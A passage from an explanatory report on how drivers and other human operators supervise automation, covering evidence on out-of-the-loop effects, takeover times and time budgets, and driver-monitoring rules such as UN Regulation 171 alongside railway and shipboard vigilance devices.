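The averages support the lumberjack effect, but the individual results vary widely. Five of the nine experiments on failure showed worse performance with more automation, and the other four showed little change or a slight improvement. The average for awareness only just reached statistical significance. It also mixes direct measures such as SAGAT with errors that the team interpreted as signs of poor awareness, so Flach's objection about circular explanations partly applies.

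Some automation only gathers and interprets information, as when a car warns of a vehicle in the blind spot. Other automation also chooses what to do, as when a car decides to change lanes. Onnasch's team reported its most striking result from six experiments that compared the two kinds. Automation that also chooses was associated with worse performance after a failure, with a correlation of −0.90. But only two of the six experiments had measured such performance, and members of the team had carried out both. The result fits Endsley and Kiris's findings, since choosing seems to sustain comprehension, but two experiments are too little evidence for a design rule.

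Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the lumberjack effect holds outside the laboratory. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they pointed out that only 4 of the 18 experiments had used anyone other than students, and that one of those four gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. The four provide little support for the effect. An experiment with working air traffic controllers, for example, found that automation had no significant effect on any of the outcomes.

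Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews on realistic procedures in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator, using four degrees of automation that started from manual work. The crews' awareness increased with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The researchers also did not find the expected changes in workload or in performance after a failure.

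Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* that the experiment had not tested the lumberjack effect. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.) The failure was a valve that did not close. The computerised procedures helping the crew kept working, and a working aid could well help people manage a broken valve. A proper test would have required the aid itself to fail or give bad advice.

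This objection is strong but limited. Jamieson and Skraaning's scenario was realistic, since supervisors in real plants and cars often face trouble that begins outside the automation. It shows that more automation need not make people worse at handling such trouble, but it is much weaker evidence about what happens when the automation itself fails.

The objection to the experiment's measure of awareness is more damaging. Crews rated how important plant readings were, and Wickens and colleagues pointed out that an operator can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. SAGAT questions test the second kind of knowledge. The crews also gave their ratings at the end of each scenario, when they may already have worked out what had happened. The reported increase in awareness may therefore reflect general knowledge of the plant or hindsight.

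The study also had only eight crews, which may have been too few to reveal a real difference in performance. The operators' self-ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Wickens and colleagues considered these ratings important evidence and thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed them too readily. The ratings deserve some weight, but less than Wickens and colleagues gave them, because self-ratings often diverge from direct measures of awareness.

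Neither side has settled the question for expert crews, and Wickens and colleagues themselves called the evidence from complex settings ambiguous. Ordinary drivers, by contrast, get little or no training in supervising their cars, work alone, and often have a second activity competing for their attention. In these respects they resemble the laboratory students more than a licensed control-room crew. Assisted driving also automates both the choice and the execution of steering and speed, which puts it on the riskier side of Onnasch's boundary. The meta-analysis is therefore a better guide to cars than to nuclear plants, even though few of its experiments involved driving.

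### What drivers do with the attention they save

Drivers can choose to take on a second task, unlike participants in most laboratory experiments. Mütze (2024) reviewed evidence in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* that drivers take on second tasks more often when the car is helping. He wrote the paper for the European Transport Safety Council, which campaigns for stricter vehicle rules.

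A team led by Naomi Dunn found that drivers who had used assisted driving before were almost twice as likely to be distracted when the assistance was on as when they drove manually. Ian Reagan and colleagues found that drivers became more likely to disengage the longer they used such systems. The odds of having both hands off the wheel or handling a phone rose significantly compared with manual driving. This increase over time fits the idea that people relax as they learn that a system usually works, because a novelty effect would fade.

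In these comparisons of everyday driving, drivers choose when to turn the assistance on, and they probably use it more on clear motorways, where some would have picked up a phone anyway. Unless researchers compare similar roads and traffic, part of the difference between assisted and manual driving may come from the conditions. This is less of a problem for Reagan's trend over time, although drivers may also become bolder about where they use the system.

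Distraction matters because it lengthens drivers' glances away from the road. Mütze cites a 2006 study of everyday driving by Sheila Klauer and colleagues, in which glances away of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That study predates modern steering assistance, which may make a long glance less dangerous while it works, since it keeps the car in its lane. If the assistance fails during the glance, the driver may be worse off than a manual driver, because the steering wheel has given them no cue to look up.

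Some of this behaviour is deliberate, unlike the vigilance decline that Mackworth observed in participants who were trying to detect signals but could not keep it up. A driver who opens a message chooses to look away from the road, as did the safety driver in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 before the test car killed a pedestrian. A warning or a penalty may change such a choice, but it cannot keep a supervisor who is already trying attentive indefinitely.

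### When fewer failures leave more of them unhandled

If people check a reliable system less carefully, making it more reliable could in principle make it more dangerous. Whether it does depends on the rate of unhandled failures, which is the automation's failure rate times the share of failures that the driver fails to notice and correct in time.

Suppose an assisted car fails once every 1,000 kilometres and its driver misses 1 per cent of the failures, so that one failure goes unhandled every 100,000 kilometres. The manufacturer then improves the car so that it fails only once every 10,000 kilometres. All the figures in the table are assumptions chosen to show how the failure rate and the driver's miss rate interact.

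| System | Failures | Share missed | Unhandled failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | One per 1,000 km | 1% | One per 100,000 km |
| Improved, with a much less attentive driver | One per 10,000 km | 20% | One per 50,000 km |
| Improved, with a slightly less attentive driver | One per 10,000 km | 5% | One per 200,000 km |

In the second row, the car fails a tenth as often but its driver misses twenty times the share of failures, so unhandled failures double. In the third row, the share missed rises only fivefold, so unhandled failures fall by half. They would stay the same if the driver missed 10 per cent of failures. Improving reliability reduces unhandled failures as long as the share missed grows by a smaller factor than the failure rate shrinks.

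The effect also depends on how many failures people missed before the automation improved. If the driver of the original car already missed 20 per cent, one failure would go unhandled every 5,000 kilometres. Even if the driver of the improved car missed every failure, one would go unhandled only every 10,000 kilometres. Better automation can therefore make unhandled failures more frequent only where people were catching most failures to begin with.

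The experiment with the four gauges illustrates the favourable case. People whose software had constant reliability missed a similar share of failures whether it left them two or seven to catch in each block. The more reliable version therefore resulted in roughly two-sevenths as many unhandled failures, despite their complacency. The share may not stay as stable between a car that fails every day and one that fails once a year.

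The calculation also treats all failures as equally dangerous and equally easy to catch. Engineers tend to fix the common, well-understood failures first, so the remaining ones may be stranger and harder to recognise. A driver of the improved car could then miss a larger share of them while paying as much attention as before.

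## How awareness returns after a call to take over

An alert can bring an inattentive driver back before a failure does harm, but only if it comes early enough. How early it must come depends on the driver's takeover time, which is how long the driver needs to resume control after an alert. Researchers have timed thousands of drivers, mostly in simulators, who on average began to steer or brake within about three seconds. Understanding the surrounding traffic takes longer, and some drivers take far longer than average to respond at all.

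### From the alert to a steady car

Suppose the car approaching the roadworks has conditional automation, and its driver is reading a message on a phone when the transition demand sounds. The driver has to hear the tone and recognise what it means, look up, put the phone down and get hands and feet to the controls. Then the driver has to regain awareness of the road by finding the cones, seeing that the lane ends, noticing the lorry and judging whether it is catching up. Only then can the driver make an informed choice between braking and moving over, act on it and steady the car.

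These stages overlap, since people reach for the wheel while still looking up and may brake before checking a mirror. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) lists much the same stages and defines takeover time as the interval from the alert, or from the critical event if there is no alert, to the driver's intervention.

An eye tracker can record when the driver looks up, and the wheel and pedals can record the first input, but no sensor can record when the driver understands the situation. The measurement therefore ends with a movement, commonly when the driver has turned the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* points out that researchers have not agreed on where a takeover begins and ends. Most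 start timing at the alert, but one scheme the paper describes starts when the driver's hands and feet are back on the controls.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), calls this first input "conscious", but the thresholds cannot confirm that it is. A driver startled by the alarm may brake without knowing what is ahead, and the data will still show a quick takeover.

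### Hands return before understanding

Two groups of researchers cited in Liang and colleagues' review found that the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed from one scenario to another, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. This suggests that drivers touch the controls before they understand the traffic, since a more complicated scene should otherwise delay them.

*Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* describes a similar pattern. Thirty people drove 18 simulated scenarios that differed in visibility, the gap to the vehicle ahead and how that vehicle accelerated. Drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react, and none of these conditions changed that time significantly. The gap and the acceleration of the vehicle ahead did affect the next phase, in which drivers brought the car under control. Drivers seem to have dealt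 with much of the difficulty after their first response.

In *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?* (2017), Zhenji Lu, Xander Coster and Joost de Winter tested how quickly people can build up a picture of the traffic around them. Participants watched animated clips of motorway traffic lasting between 1 and 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the cars on a plan of the road and judged how fast each was moving relative to their own. They placed the cars more accurately after longer clips, with the improvement levelling off at around 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgements of speed were still improving at 20 seconds.

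Drivers need those speeds to project what will happen next. After a few seconds, the driver at the roadworks may know that there is a lorry on the left but not whether it will fill the gap. A real driver can ignore most of the surrounding cars, so the laboratory task may have demanded more than a takeover does. But the participants did not have to put down a phone or control a car while they watched.

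Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) compared drivers' quick reactions with more considered ones in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*. Each of the 57 drivers faced nine takeovers on a simulated motorway, with varying traffic and a memory task of varying difficulty. The alert came seven seconds before the car would have hit a crash scene. Drivers had to press a button to switch to manual control and then change lanes. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers.

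The researchers built models to predict each reaction from the driver's age, experience and driving style. They then added measures of situational awareness, taken from ratings and eye movements, and of "spare capacity", which is how capable drivers felt minus how demanding they found the task. Adding awareness reduced the prediction error by about 9 per cent for pressing the button and 10 per cent for looking back at the road. Spare capacity made no reliable difference to either. For takeover time, spare capacity reduced the error by about 12 per cent and awareness by 6 per cent.

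An alert driver seems to react faster to the alarm, but taking control depends more on how difficult the situation feels. The finding is tentative because drivers rated their awareness and their capacity after each takeover, when they already knew how it had gone. Some of the awareness questions also came from SART, whose scores tend to follow confidence and workload.

The physical stages can still take noticeable time. In a separate experiment, Zhang and three co-authors found that drivers took longer to move their arms from another activity to the controls than to perceive and process the alert. But a driver who has processed the alert may know nothing about the lorry.

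### What makes a takeover faster or slower

Zhang and colleagues combined 129 experiments published between 2000 and 2018, with 4,556 participants in total. Their 520 average takeover times, one for each group or condition, ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The overall average was 2.72 seconds.

The researchers first compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which isolates the effect of one change. They also built a statistical model of all 520 averages. Its baseline was an urgent takeover from a car at Level 3 or above, with a sound alert, a visual task that left the hands free and no other traffic to consider. The model estimated a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for this situation. The table shows how much other conditions lengthened or shortened that time.

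| Condition | Average change within experiments | Change in the model |
|---|---|---|
| More time available | +1.35 s | +1.28 s |
| Holding a device | +1.33 s | +0.56 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s | +0.20 s |
| Other road users to consider | +0.49 s | +0.43 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s | Not included |
| Second takeover instead of the first | −1.00 s | Not included |
| Alert that the driver could anticipate | −0.54 s | Not included |

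The within-experiment figures for other road users, closed eyes and anticipated alerts come from five or fewer experiments each, so they are less certain than the rest.

The time budget, which is the time between the alert and the moment the person must be in control, has one of the largest effects on how quickly people take over. They take longer when they have more time. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reviewed 25 earlier studies and found that drivers with budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds took on average 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds, respectively. In a separate experiment, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took 19.8 seconds.

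Zhang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how fast drivers can respond from how fast they feel they need to. Drivers who have time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat first. A regulator therefore cannot treat takeover time as a fixed human limit and add a margin. A very short takeover time may even be a bad sign, because several experiments found that drivers in a hurry braked or steered dangerously hard.

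How much another activity slows a takeover depends on whether it occupies the hands or eyes. Holding a device slows people considerably, and a visual task slows them a little. Listening, talking and memory tasks had no significant effect on average takeover times. Zhang and colleagues concluded that drivers should not use handheld devices if a takeover might be urgent.

*When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) also found that mental load mattered less than the researchers had expected. In a simulator, 38 drivers with an average age of 28 each took over six times. In three takeovers a pedestrian walked into the road and stopped, and in the other three a stationary vehicle blocked the left lane. Beforehand, the drivers either had no extra task, held a conversation, or did a memory task in which they compared each item with the one two places earlier.

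The researchers timed the drivers from the first control input, when takeover time ends, until they had stopped, changed lanes or passed the hazard. This interval averaged about 15 seconds for the pedestrian and 9 seconds for the blocked lane when the drivers had no extra task. Neither conversation nor the memory task changed it reliably. Drivers also braked harder and less steadily for the pedestrian than for the blocked lane.

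The finding about the hazard is more convincing than the finding about mental load. Drivers rated the takeovers with the memory task as less mentally demanding than those without any task, so the task may not have increased their mental load as intended. Part of the difference between the hazards may come from the events themselves, since a moving pedestrian gives the driver more to wait for than a stationary vehicle. Even so, first touching the brake was only a small part of the takeover with either hazard.

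Traffic adds time because the driver has more to check. In an experiment by Moritz Körber and colleagues, young drivers without another task took 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. Older drivers were about as fast. Another team found that older drivers were slower, and Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age in the six experiments that compared age groups. They suggest that older drivers may compensate by taking over promptly even when they don't need to. They also recommend testing people over 80, whom researchers have rarely studied.

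There is much less evidence on fatigue. Closing the eyes beforehand adds more than a second, but few papers recorded how drowsy the drivers were or how long the car had been driving itself. In Liang and colleagues' experiment with 57 drivers, the alert came after only 30 to 60 seconds of automation, which is too short to reproduce the decline in vigilance over a long drive.

Practice also makes the published averages better than first-time performance. In 92 of the 129 experiments, participants went through more than one condition, and people were about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first. Someone whose car has driven itself without trouble for months is more like a first-time participant than a practiced one, and may have forgotten what the alert sounds like.

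Only 5 of the 129 experiments used a real car. More realistic simulators did not produce reliably different averages, but participants don't fear injury in a simulator and so may feel less pressure to hurry. Liang and colleagues' review calculates an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real vehicles, reported by four manufacturers. Those drivers were probably trained to test automated cars and were watching for trouble, so an ordinary owner may well be slower.

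### Why an average is the wrong basis for a rule

Eriksson and Stanton also ran their own experiment on non-urgent takeovers. They asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when the car prompted them, after either reading a newspaper or monitoring the car. Drivers who had been reading responded more slowly, and their times varied more.

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's *Over to You, Automation* (2017) reports takeover times of 1.9 to 25.7 seconds at a simulated speed of 70 miles per hour. The car would travel about 60 metres during the fastest response and about 800 during the slowest. The slowest driver could probably have reacted sooner in an emergency, but a driver who does not yet understand the situation may not recognise one. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) concludes that designers should consider the whole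 range of times as well as the average.

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses because they cannot fall below zero but have no upper limit. This matters when setting a time budget. In a 2018 experiment by Li and colleagues, in which drivers were reading before the alert, younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average (standard deviation 1.79) and older drivers took 4.33 seconds (standard deviation 1.84).

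The shares below are estimates that assume individual times follow a log-normal curve. Zhang and colleagues found that this right-skewed curve fit the averages from different experiments better than a symmetrical bell curve.

| Time budget | Younger drivers who need longer | Older drivers who need longer |
|---|---|---|
| The group's own average | 41% | 42% |
| 7 seconds | 5% | 8% |
| 10 seconds | 0.8% | 1.2% |

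A time limit equal to the average takeover time would be too short for about four drivers in ten. Seven seconds, a common choice in experiments, would still be too short for between one in twenty and one in twelve. Ten seconds is enough for nearly everyone, but if a fleet of cars issued 100,000 takeover requests a day, around 1,000 drivers would not have begun to steer or brake when the time ran out.

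The slowest drivers may take longer to take over than the curve suggests, because it leaves out drivers who have fallen asleep, and published averages generally leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from extreme cases, beyond even the slowest one in 100,000, and that their analysis cannot establish a safe time budget.

They also found that the average and the spread rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver therefore tend to slow the slowest drivers even more. A rule that adds the same margin to every average would protect drivers least in the conditions where they need the most time.

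### How far a car travels in ten seconds

At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 36.1 metres every second, or about 361 metres in 10 seconds, a time that also appears in the rules for conditional automation. Suppose a stationary obstacle blocks the road 361 metres ahead when the alert sounds, and the car keeps its speed until the driver brakes. The driver then has to stop within the remaining distance.

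| Driver starts braking after | Distance already covered | Distance left | Deceleration needed to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.72 s | 98 m | 263 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 5 s | 181 m | 181 m | 3.6 m/s² |
| 7 s | 253 m | 108 m | 6.0 m/s² |
| 9 s | 325 m | 36 m | 18 m/s² |

The deceleration needed to stop in time is the speed squared divided by twice the distance left. An ordinary car on a dry road can manage roughly 8 to 10 m/s², but drivers in Azimi and colleagues' experiment braked for the pedestrian at an average of about 3.3 m/s² when they had no extra task. The driver who responds after 7 seconds has to brake very hard. The driver who responds after 9 seconds is within the ten-second budget but cannot stop in time and has to steer round the obstacle, perhaps without having checked the next lane. This problem is much smaller if the car slows down before the driver responds.

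The time budget therefore has to cover the manoeuvre as well as the reaction. Liang and colleagues' review expresses this as

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer,

where the buffer is extra time for the driver to act without rushing. The review lists 11 experiments whose researchers recommended budgets of between 5 and 15 seconds. In the ten that reported takeover times, these averaged 2.65 seconds, which left an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. The reviewers suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

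The evidence for that estimate is weak because in 8 of the 11 experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. The buffer therefore partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test, and they might have recommended longer ones if they had tested them. The experiments are better evidence that four or five seconds is usually too short than that nine is enough.

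The reviewers also argue that a budget can be too long. They describe an inverted U, in which results improve as drivers get more time and then gradually decline. A driver who sees nothing wrong may mistake an early alert for a false alarm and ignore it. But this decline is mainly in comfort and efficiency, while safety stays high, so for a safety rule, a budget that is too short is the greater danger. Preferences differ too, and older participants in one experiment preferred 45 seconds to 15.

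Liang and colleagues therefore favour adaptive budgets, in which the car predicts how long this driver will need and times the alert to match. This would help a driver whose hands are full, provided the prediction is right. The car must also identify the problem early enough. A map can show the end of a permitted stretch of motorway kilometres in advance, but not a load that fell off a lorry a minute ago. Zhang and colleagues recommend sensors that look further ahead and communication between vehicles, because no alert can come before the car has identified the problem.

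### When no alert comes

In a silent failure, the automation gives no alert. In the experiments that Zhang and colleagues combined, drivers who received an alert responded on average 0.58 seconds sooner than those who did not. This seems a modest delay, equal to about 20 metres of travel at 130 kilometres per hour.

The figure probably understates the danger. In experiments without an alert, researchers measure takeover time from the start of a critical event, such as a vehicle ahead braking, and the average leaves out participants who never react. People in a simulator also expect something to happen. In the complacency experiments described earlier, the main problem was that people missed silent failures altogether, which an average response time does not measure.

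A simple comparison of all 520 averages is even more misleading because it makes alerts appear to slow people down. Conditions without an alert averaged 2.40 seconds and conditions with one averaged 2.75, but experiments without alerts more often involved assisted driving, where the driver was already supposed to be watching. Zhang and colleagues' model, which accounts for such differences, associates sound and vibration alerts with faster responses.

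Designers can choose how much time a driver gets in an announced takeover, but after a silent failure the time depends on the car's speed and position. A car 1.8 metres wide, centred in a lane 3.6 metres wide, crosses the line after 1.8 seconds if its steering assistance stops without warning and it drifts sideways at half a metre per second. Zhang and colleagues' model estimates that an urgent takeover from assisted driving during a visual task takes 1.62 seconds on average with a sound alert. The model's figures imply about 2.0 seconds without the sound, by which time the car has crossed the line. A driver who has just begun a two-second glance at a phone when the assistance stops may not see the drift until the glance ends.

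Even a driver who is watching has to decide whether the car has failed. At the roadworks, the driver may briefly be unable to tell whether the steering assistance will follow the cones or drive through them. A transition demand removes that doubt. If the car fails without warning, a driver who trusts it may wait to see whether it corrects itself, which uses up time needed for steering. Some displays are designed to shorten this wait by showing what the automation has detected and what it is about to do.

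The risk is different under conditional automation, because the person may legitimately be looking at something else. If the car fails to detect that it has reached its limits, the ten seconds for taking over never start, and the person may learn of the problem only from a sudden movement or a chance look at the road. A longer time budget would not help, so the car has to detect its limits reliably. Under assisted driving, the driver is supposed to detect them, so carmakers and regulators try to check that the driver is watching.

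## Checks on hands, eyes and responses

A check on a supervisor has four parts. A sensor registers something the person does, such as turning a wheel or looking at the road. A threshold sets how long the person may go without doing it. After that time, the machine gives increasingly insistent warnings. If nobody responds, it comes to a controlled stop, switches itself off or refuses further use (a lockout). The sensor registers behaviour that usually accompanies attention, so the check fails whenever either occurs without the other.

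### Pedals on trains and alarms on ships

Railways used such checks long before carmakers did. The oldest kind, the dead man's handle or pedal, applies the brakes when the driver releases it, but it can fail to detect that a driver is incapacitated. In 2003 a driver had a heart attack while driving a passenger train near Waterfall, south of Sydney, and the official inquiry concluded that the weight of his legs had kept the pedal down. The train derailed on a curve and seven people died.

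A vigilance device requires a repeated action instead of constant pressure. In the usual German version, the driver holds down a pedal and must release it briefly at least every 30 seconds. If the driver does not, a lamp lights, a tone sounds 2.5 seconds later, and the train begins to brake 2.5 seconds after that. At 160 kilometres per hour, the train covers nearly 1.6 kilometres between the last release of the pedal and the start of braking.

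A drowsy driver can sometimes keep releasing a vigilance pedal, although an unconscious one cannot. After two freight trains collided at Thompsontown, Pennsylvania, in 1988, the US National Transportation Safety Board suspected that an exhausted engineer had kept resetting his vigilance device by reflex. Britain's Automatic Warning System has a similar problem. It sounds a horn in the cab as the train approaches a caution or stop signal and applies the brakes unless the driver presses a button. On a busy line, drivers press the button so often that they can cancel the warning without taking in the signal. Accident reports cannot be used to work out how often drivers respond while half asleep, because they omit the journeys on which nothing went wrong.

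Many newer devices restart their timer whenever the driver uses the throttle, brake or horn, so the driver has to respond separately only after not using the controls for a while. This helps much less in an automated vehicle, where the supervisor may have no reason to touch the controls for an hour.

On ships, the officer on watch has to reset a bridge watch alarm every 3 to 12 minutes. Under the International Maritime Organization's 2002 standard, a missed reset first triggers a light, then an alarm on the bridge 15 seconds later. After another 15 seconds, the alarm sounds in the cabin of the master or another officer, and later it alerts more of the crew. Someone else can therefore take over even if the officer on watch stays asleep. A driver alone in a car has no colleague to take over, so the only backup is the car itself.

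A watch alarm also has to be switched on to work. In 2013 the cargo ship *Danio* ran aground off the Farne Islands while the officer on watch was asleep, and British investigators found that nobody had turned it on.

### What a car can sense

A car's driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to infer the driver's attention from hands, gaze, head position or eyelids. The simplest kind measures the slight twisting force of a hand resting on the steering wheel, though some wheels sense touch instead. A camera facing the driver can track the head and eyes, and it usually uses infrared light so that it works at night.

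For years, the European rules on assisted driving, in UN Regulation 79 on steering equipment, required cars to check only the driver's hands. Mütze recounts that the Dutch Safety Board criticised those rules in 2019 for doing too little to keep drivers attentive. Their intended successor, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), requires cars to check both hands and eyes. UNECE's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations writes technical rules that the European Union, Japan and other members apply when they approve a new model. The United States and Canada do not use them.

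Regulation 171 came into force on 22 September 2024. It treats drivers as disengaged when they take their hands off the wheel, or when their gaze or head points away from every area that matters for driving at that moment. The manufacturer specifies these areas, which might include a mirror before a lane change but must not include the dashboard or instrument panel. Mütze's organisation, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), had proposed this exclusion because the touch screen in many cars shows music and apps alongside information about the drive.

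A driver who looks back at the road counts as engaged again after a period that the manufacturer chooses to suit the situation, with a minimum of 200 milliseconds. If the car applied only this minimum and the five-second limit, a driver could repeatedly look at a phone for 4.9 seconds and glance up for 0.2 seconds, spending about 96 per cent of the time looking at the phone without triggering a warning. To prevent this, the regulation requires manufacturers to respond to repeated short looks away, for example by demanding a longer look at the road, but lets them decide the details.

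UNECE acknowledges in the introduction to Regulation 171 that these systems detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver's mind is on the task.

### Warning times and distances

The three sets of European rules allow very different delays. The table takes the times for Regulation 79 and the EU's distraction warning from Mütze, and those for Regulation 171 from its final text. The distances assume a constant 130 kilometres per hour. All the delays are upper limits, so manufacturers may set shorter ones.

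| Rule and behaviour | First warning | Stronger warning | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 79, hands off | 15 s (542 m) | 30 s (1,083 m) | Assistance switches off at 60 s (2,167 m) |
| Regulation 171, hands off, eyes not confirmed on the road | 5 s (181 m) | 15 s (542 m) | Car begins a controlled stop at 25 s (903 m) |
| Regulation 171, hands off, eyes confirmed on the road | 10 s (361 m) | 20 s (722 m) | Car begins a controlled stop at 30 s (1,083 m) |
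| Regulation 171, eyes off the road | 5 s (181 m) | 8 s (289 m) | Car begins a controlled stop at 18 s (650 m) |
| EU distraction warning, eyes off the road | 3.5 s (126 m) | – | Warning only |

Between the stronger warning and the stop, a driver whose eyes are still off the road also receives a "direct control alert", no later than the 13-second mark. This alert tells the driver to resume steering, or both steering and speed control, without assistance. The first request to put hands back on the wheel may be purely visual, but a request to look at the road normally needs a sound or vibration as well, because the driver is looking elsewhere.

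Since July 2026 every new car in the EU has needed a distraction warning, which applies whether or not the car is helping to drive. Its 3.5-second limit is stricter than the one for assisted cars, but it applies only above 50 kilometres per hour, and exceptional circumstances can add 1.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 kilometres per hour the limit is six seconds. Mütze thinks this is backwards, because people walk and cycle where cars drive slowly. In six seconds at 50 kilometres per hour a car travels 83 metres, which is less than it travels in 3.5 seconds on the motorway, but a child can step into the road long before the car has gone that far. The minimum requirements also cover only long looks towards the lap or feet, so a driver reading a phone mounted on the dashboard may get no warning.

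According to Mütze, the drafters of Regulation 171 got five seconds by adding the exceptional 1.5 seconds to the normal 3.5. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car travels 54 metres in the extra 1.5 seconds. He asked for a limit of 3.5 seconds or, preferably, two, citing Klauer and colleagues' finding that longer glances are dangerous. That finding predates modern steering assistance, so it cannot show what the limit should be for assisted cars. But it is hard to justify giving drivers of these cars more time, because they are more tempted to look away.

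Drowsiness needs a different check because a tired driver may face the road the whole time. The EU has required a drowsiness warning in all new cars since July 2024. The software looks for signs such as erratic steering or slow eyelid movements and must warn a driver who is struggling to stay awake. In 2026 the World Forum adopted a UN regulation based on the EU's drowsiness rules by 35 votes to none, according to *Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) System* (2026), an entry in GlobalAutoRegs' database of vehicle rules. Regulation 171 separately requires assisted cars to check for signs of disengagement, such as drowsiness, when a driver has made no input for a long time.

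### When the driver does not respond

Under Regulation 79, the steering assistance eventually switches off. This makes sense when a driver is ignoring the warnings, since most people will grab the wheel when the car stops steering itself, but if the driver has fainted, it removes the only thing keeping the car in its lane. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, raised this objection in *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* (2020).

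Regulation 171 requires a controlled stop instead. If the car can change lanes after the driver confirms, or without driver input, it must also be able to do so during an emergency stop on a motorway. It then tries to reach a slower lane or the hard shoulder if it can do so safely. The car may still stop in a live lane, which is hazardous, but otherwise it would keep moving with nobody supervising it.

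The IIHS had recommended a similar sequence four years earlier. It begins with a brief visual reminder, then adds a sound or vibration, then uses all three together. If these fail, the car pulses its brakes, which is hard for a driver to overlook. Finally, it turns on its hazard lights and slows to a stop. The institute wanted carmakers to adopt all its recommendations, which also included limiting where the system works and keeping the driver involved in steering. It warned that adopting only some of them could make a system more dangerous.

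The two approaches differ most on lockout. The IIHS would lock the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after a single emergency stop, or after a set number of reminders. Regulation 171 requires a lockout at least when prolonged inattention has led to more than one such stop, and the lockout lasts until the driver next switches off the car. Under this rule, a driver who needs a stronger warning every few minutes but always responds in time may keep using the assistance indefinitely, unless the manufacturer chooses a stricter rule.

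### Whether the checks keep drivers ready

Trent Victor and colleagues tested the assumption behind all these rules in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018). On a test track, drivers supervised a highly reliable assisted car for about 30 minutes. The vehicle ahead then left the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the assistance did not respond. Reminders had kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, and some drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and their duty to supervise. Still, 21 of 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it.

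Like the driver who trusted the car to follow the cones, these drivers saw the hazard but expected the car to deal with it. The test included only 76 drivers, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 18 to 39 per cent. People on a test track may also assume that the organisers will keep them safe, which could make them slower to intervene than on a public road. But even a much lower rate would be serious, because these drivers would have passed every attention check in the table.

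Reminders change what drivers do with their hands and eyes. In 2024 the IIHS reported on 14 people who each drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. They drove about 12,000 miles using its Autopilot driver assistance and received 3,858 warnings, an average of about one every three miles. They usually responded within a few seconds, and they let fewer warnings escalate as the weeks passed.

The drivers may have learned to watch the road more closely, or only to respond to the car sooner, as train drivers do with a pedal. Either explanation fits the warnings, because a quick tug on the wheel is enough for the sensor in both cases. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not turning it enough for the sensor to detect. Drivers in that position learn to move the wheel, which has little to do with watching for hazards.

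The IIHS also rates the safeguards in cars on sale. In its first ratings, in March 2024, it rated 11 of 14 assisted driving systems poor, two marginal and one, from Lexus, acceptable. The institute considers whether a system monitors both the driver's face and hands, how its warnings escalate, and whether it locks out inattentive drivers. The ratings measure how closely the design of these safeguards follows the institute's recommendations, not how many crashes they prevent, so they cannot establish how much safer a better-rated car would be.

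Crash investigators linked several deaths to overreliance on Tesla's Autopilot, including that of a driver in Mountain View, California, who was playing a game on his phone in 2018 when his car steered into a motorway divider. In December 2023, after a long investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Tesla recalled about two million vehicles to strengthen Autopilot's existing safeguards. A software update added more prominent warnings, extra checks when a driver switches on the steering assistance, and suspension for drivers who repeatedly fail to pay attention.

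When NHTSA closed that investigation in April 2024, it reported that in 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds before impact. That would normally have given an attentive driver time to brake or steer. The agency also opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had worked, citing crashes in updated cars and the fact that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Crashes after an update do not prove that it had no effect, since a successful update would reduce crashes without eliminating them. To measure the effect, the agency would need to compare crash rates before and after the update, over similar distances and on similar roads.

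### Evasion, false alarms and privacy

People also defeat checks deliberately. Mütze notes that in some cars a weight on the steering wheel is enough to imitate a hand, and he describes a video of American cars driving with nobody in the driver's seat. The inquiry into a 1986 rail collision that killed 23 people near Hinton, Alberta, found that train crews often held down the dead man's pedal with a heavy object such as a worn brake shoe.

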